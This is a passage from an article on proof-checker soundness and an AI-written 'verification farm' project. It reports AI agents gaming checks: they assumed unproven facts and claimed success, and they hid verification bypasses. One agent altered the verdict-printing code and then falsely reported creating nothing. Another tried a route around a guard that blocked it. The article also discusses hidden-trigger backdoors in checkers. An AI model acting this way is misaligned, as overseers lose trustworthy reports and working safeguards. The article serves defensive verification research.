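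The number of entries also doesn't show how many independent checks a team could combine. Lean4lean reimplements the official kernel in Lean, and according to the Lean Kernel Arena, it probably shares some of the same bugs. It shared the Collatz bug, but Lean's developers believe it did not have the bug that defeated both the official kernel and nanoda. A team that wants a third checker would do better to choose one for how differently it works than for its rank.

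### Whether kernels have grown too large

Lawrence Paulson, who co-created Isabelle, drew a lesson from the episode about how people design proof assistants. He began his post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, by admitting that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. According to Hacker News readers who quoted and summarised his objection, he thinks systems that store whole proofs as data seem to need too much in the kernel.

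HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines long and has no built-in support for recursive functions. Code outside the kernel constructs them from simpler ideas and proves the facts that users need about them. As in LCF, an error in that code can't produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel, by contrast, handles inductive types itself and evaluates recursive functions. The Collatz bug and several of the other problems that the developers fixed that summer were in its code for inductive types. If Lean had built those types outside the kernel, the same programming mistake would probably have caused a failed definition instead of a false theorem.

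There are good reasons for the larger kernel. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that people want to use Lean and Rocq as programming languages, with proofs about programs they can run. Stored proofs also have to be reasonably small, and writing out every step of a long calculation would make them enormous. Storing proofs improves safety because a separate program such as nanoda can then check them. This isn't possible if the kernel checks each step as it happens and keeps no record, although HOL Light can record its proofs for transfer to another system.

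A smaller logic would not have prevented every bug, either. The memory bug was in the system that runs Lean programs, and some versions of Lean also relied on an outdated arithmetic library that could give wrong answers in rare cases. Any kernel depends on software like this, however short its own code is. Independent checkers such as nanoda help because nanoda doesn't use Lean's memory system. One commenter raised the risk that a model might find it easier to tamper with the copy of the checker people download than to find a flaw in the checker. Neither a smaller logic nor independent checkers address that risk.

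Paulson's argument and de Moura's are compatible. A smaller kernel would have less code that could contain mistakes, and a second checker catches some of the mistakes that remain. For a team that already uses Lean, adding an up-to-date independent checker is much easier than moving to a different logic.

Developers can also prove that the kernel's code is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports such proofs for parts of the kernel, and the work has already exposed one soundness bug. Those proofs are written in Lean, so a bug in the official kernel could cause it to accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. Running the proofs through a separately written checker would reduce that risk.

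## A case in which models wrote the checkers as well

People wrote the Lean kernel and the independent checkers that accepted false proofs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the code, including the checkers, and all the proofs. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. Nearly all the agents ran the same model, Claude Opus 5.5.

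### What a verifier's approval left open

The project followed an earlier one, described in *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), in which agents wrote security software in the language Ada and a verifier, GNATprove, checked it. GNATprove proved 49,280 claims, but the software still contained errors. In a program for secure remote logins, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the formula. The fault appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with a standard remote-login program.

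In another module, an agent couldn't complete some proofs, so it told the verifier to assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent started marking code as outside the verifier's scope instead. Automatically banning these markings would have been wrong because some code, such as code that handles network connections, belongs outside that scope.

The earlier project also trusted the verifier and its solvers. Verus, the Rust verifier in the later project, turns a program and its specification into queries for the SMT solver z3 and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. A wrong result from z3 could therefore let a false claim through. The Yin-Yang project, which tests solvers, lists 386 soundness bugs in z3, of which developers have fixed 256. One of its methods, from *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, joins two formulas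 that are known to have solutions. It takes a variable *x* from one and *y* from the other, defines *z* as *x* + *y*, and replaces some occurrences of *x* with *z* − *y* and of *y* with *z* − *x*. The joined formula must also have a solution, so a solver that returns "unsatisfiable" is wrong.

### How the farm works

Philipp calls the new system a verification farm. It counts a solver's answer only if a verified checker accepts a certificate for that answer. The farm covers Boolean solvers, whose certificates use the LRAT format, and SMT solvers, for which the agents extended z3 to write certificates. It also covers answer-set solvers, which search for solutions to a set of rules and can report that a solution is the best possible.

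For each format, agents first write a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle. It defines what the solver's input means and what an accepted certificate must establish. Other agents search it for counterexamples, and the human judges whether it expresses the intended meaning. The farm then *freezes* the specification, meaning that a program refuses the implementing agents' attempts to change it. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the problem with evidence but can't edit the file, even if the specification is wrong.

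Separate agents then write two checkers for the format. One comes from Isabelle and has a soundness proof. The other is a much faster Rust program, which Verus verifies against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions. The two are not fully independent, because the agents that write the Rust version read the Isabelle one. Queries about fixed-width and floating-point numbers have only an Isabelle checker.

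Each artifact comes with a *trust manifest*, which lists its trusted base and gives a reason for each entry. The trusted base includes verification bypasses, unverified parsers and the routines that print verdicts. A scanner compares the bypasses in the code with those in the manifest and fails the artifact if they differ. Before the farm adopts any work, a different agent rebuilds it from scratch and reruns every check, because an agent's report on its own work doesn't count as evidence.

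Verus relies on z3 to verify the Rust checkers, whose purpose is to check z3. The farm avoids this circularity by also running the Isabelle checkers on z3's answers about the Rust checkers. The Isabelle checkers' soundness depends on Isabelle's proof kernel and some compilers, but not on z3 or Verus.

The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, and the human had to review only about 5,100 lines of specifications and their copies. But the farm also relies on up to 9,800 lines of unverified parsers, drivers, output routines and enforcement tools, which no human reviewed.

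### Where the 3,726 certified queries came from

Verus generated 3,726 queries for 20 Rust packages, and the farm certified them all. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710, and the Isabelle checker for fixed-width numbers accepted the other 16. Certification took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus had taken to verify the packages.

But 3,533 of the queries, or 95%, came from the farm's own three Rust checkers. The rest came from 17 example packages, nine from an earlier tutorial of Philipp's and eight that an agent had written to survey Verus's features before anyone designed the certificate format. The perfect score therefore shows that the format covers the code it was built for, and Philipp doesn't claim that it would cover other code. Verus's standard library may be a better guide to how well the format covers other code. The farm certified 95.9% of the library's proof obligations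 and had to rely on z3's results without certificates for the remaining 87.

For answer-set solving, both checkers accepted proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs. These test programs had also served as the agents' target during development.

Certification also doesn't cover the early stages of Verus's translation. The project's version of Verus has three known bugs in those stages, each of which lets an ordinary program with no bypass "prove" something false. The farm would certify such a proof because the query that reaches z3 is unsatisfiable. These bugs don't undermine the farm's own checkers, since the Isabelle versions don't use Verus. But a team that used the farm to judge Rust code from an untrusted model would still be exposed to them.

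### Wrong answers from established tools

With verified checkers to compare against, the agents found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers.

The proof checkers accepted "proofs" that satisfiable formulas had no solution. One, drat-trim, reads a number with a leading zero in base eight, so it treats variable 010 as variable 8. If a formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 010 to be false, drat-trim reports a contradiction that doesn't exist. A companion program, lrat-check, accepted a final step with no justification. The third, lrat-trim, accepted a conclusion drawn from "*x* or not *x*", which rules nothing out.

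The solver z3 wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" when given a problem about a set *B* that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members when joined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions. The answer-set solver clasp reported that a program with two solutions had none, and in another case it reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed. Two other solvers, Boolector and Bitwuzla, misapplied a rule about which definition a name refers to.

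The remaining defect produced a valid proof of the wrong problem. *Sundance* (2026) presents a new SMT solver for program verification, designed from the start to produce proofs. A script for an SMT solver can make a temporary assumption and later withdraw it. In Philipp's example, the script assumes that *x* = 1, withdraws this, and then assumes that *x* = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, returned "unsatisfiable", and supplied a proof that *x* can't be both 1 and 2. The farm's LRAT checker accepted the proof because every step was correct. The farm's SMT checkers avoid this mistake by reading the original script and requiring that every assumption in the proof still be in force.

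None of the SMT solver defects affects the kinds of query that the farm certifies, so they don't show that Verus accepted a false proof. Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed both of its defects, and z3's maintainers had closed three reports, two of them with a fix.

### What the producing agents' tests missed

The agents also made serious mistakes, often while their own tests passed. To check the last step of Verus's translation, they wrote a validator based on a formal account of what Verus's intermediate language means. The account went through six independent reviews and failed four, although the validator had reported full success every time. In the fourth review, a reviewer found that two trusted programs split the same unusual name into different pieces, which allowed a false query to pass as both validated and certified.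 The agents made the two programs follow the same rules, then compared them on two million random or altered inputs and found no disagreement.

Another review examined the parser for fixed-width and floating-point queries, which has no second version. It found no fault in how the parser interpreted its input, but the parser's tests missed 15 of 18 deliberately faulty copies. Three of those 15 could have led to false acceptances, because they confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal", one kind of equality with another, or one rounding rule with another. The agents then added 101 tests, which together catch all 18 faulty copies.

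Verification had also left out the last step, in which a checker chooses which verdict to print. Testers planted six faults there by hand, and all six passed at first, including one that made a checker print "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The agents then extended the verification to cover that step.

Kirsch (2026), in *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers*, found similar faults in another verification system that models wrote without human review of its code. One program accepted a proof if the proof checker's output contained the word "VERIFIED". The checker printed "NOT VERIFIED" for a bad proof, so every proof passed. Valid proofs could never have exposed this error, which was found only when the system tested a bogus proof that was supposed to fail. Of 24 defects in the project's records, 7 were in the checks themselves. Kirsch warns that this is not an error rate, because nobody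 knows how many defects went unrecorded.

### Planting defects to test the gates

Philipp first tried to test the farm's gates directly by telling agents to deceive them. The models' safety guardrails blocked or halted the work, but one agent had already altered the code that prints a verdict. That agent stated in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp then switched to a fixed catalogue of planted defects, written by the agent that coordinated the project.

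| Kind of defect | Planted | Accepted at first | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Mistranslated query | 39 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden verification bypass | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Vacuous test | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Altered verdict message | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers accepted no false certificates. The failures came from six gaps in the ordinary code and procedures around them. Three of the gaps were in existing guards. The protection for frozen specifications blocked only some ways of changing a file, and the scan for bypasses missed code in unexpected places or with an unusual layout.

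The other three cases had no guard. The farm did not screen for vacuous tests, so it accepted tests that were empty, that compared a file with itself, or that asserted something always true. It also did not lock the contents of the routines that print verdicts. No gate required anyone to run the translation validator, although it stopped all 39 mistranslated queries. Agents ran it because they were instructed to, and they had not yet applied it to the farm's own SMT checker.

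The zeros after repair are much weaker evidence than the zeros before it, because Philipp's team wrote the repairs for these same defects. For example, the first repair against altered verdict messages stopped the original attack, but a reviewer from outside the farm then found two variants that got past it, and the agents had to protect whole files instead of single routines. A catalogue also can't include attacks that nobody has thought of.

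A more basic weakness is that the guards run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent that set out to disable them might succeed. Philipp leaves stronger separation to future work. In one case, a guard blocked the coordinating agent from deleting leftover work. The agent wasn't trying to disable the guards, but it then tried a method the guard didn't cover, and a separate permission system stopped it.

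The compression library lean-zip shows a similar contrast between verified code and the software around it. According to the essay *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, ten agents wrote the library and proved much of it correct in Lean. Over a weekend, another agent ran it more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the library's own code. However, the agent found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, and a way to crash the library through unverified code that reads archive files.

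### A backdoor the specification permits

Philipp's catalogue has one more entry, which no gate in the farm can stop. The frozen LRAT specification requires only soundness, and a checker can't violate soundness by rejecting a certificate. An agent could therefore write a checker that works normally until a hidden trigger makes it reject valid certificates, and the soundness proof would still hold. It would also hold for a checker that secretly copied its input elsewhere, because the theorem covers only the verdict.

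If the hospital installs updates to its alarm software only when their certificates pass, a checker with a hidden trigger could block an urgent repair by rejecting a valid certificate. A second checker might expose the problem by accepting the certificate, but only if it lacked the same trigger.

Nobody built these backdoors, and Philipp's argument rests on the theorem and on what each gate checks. A separate test gives it some support. The agents made 492 working programs by altering verified code, and 96 of them still passed verification. An agent classified these 96 and the six faults in the printed verdict, and concluded that 32 only rejected more than they should have.

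The specification could also require completeness, which would rule out hidden rejections, but preventing leaks would take another requirement restricting what the checker may output. Philipp concludes that only a review of the specification can close such gaps, and a reviewer has to think of each missing requirement.

### How much a second model would help

Philipp acknowledges that the project is a single case and can't show how often such failures occur. All its agents came from one model family, so separate reviews could miss the same errors. This matters less for the proofs, because different proof kernels and solvers check the two versions. The specifications, reviews and unverified parsers have no such protection. Philipp suggests using a second model family for one member of each pair.

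Experiments on code suggest this would help only partly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) combined programs by majority vote on 224 problems. With three programs, voting achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

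In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-defence experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them, and this mistake appeared across different agents and programming languages. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

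Reviews by models have a similar limit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten model judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family did not eliminate their shared errors.

Checking against a reference from outside the project may catch more errors than adding another model. In Kirsch's system, one program that runs processor instructions and another that translates them had both misread "multiply" as "add", so comparing them did not reveal the error. Kirsch later planted six shared misreadings, and the comparison missed them all. A second translation, which agents had derived from an official formal model of the processor, exposed four. A simulator generated from that official model exposed all six, although it caught one only after Kirsch improved the test inputs.
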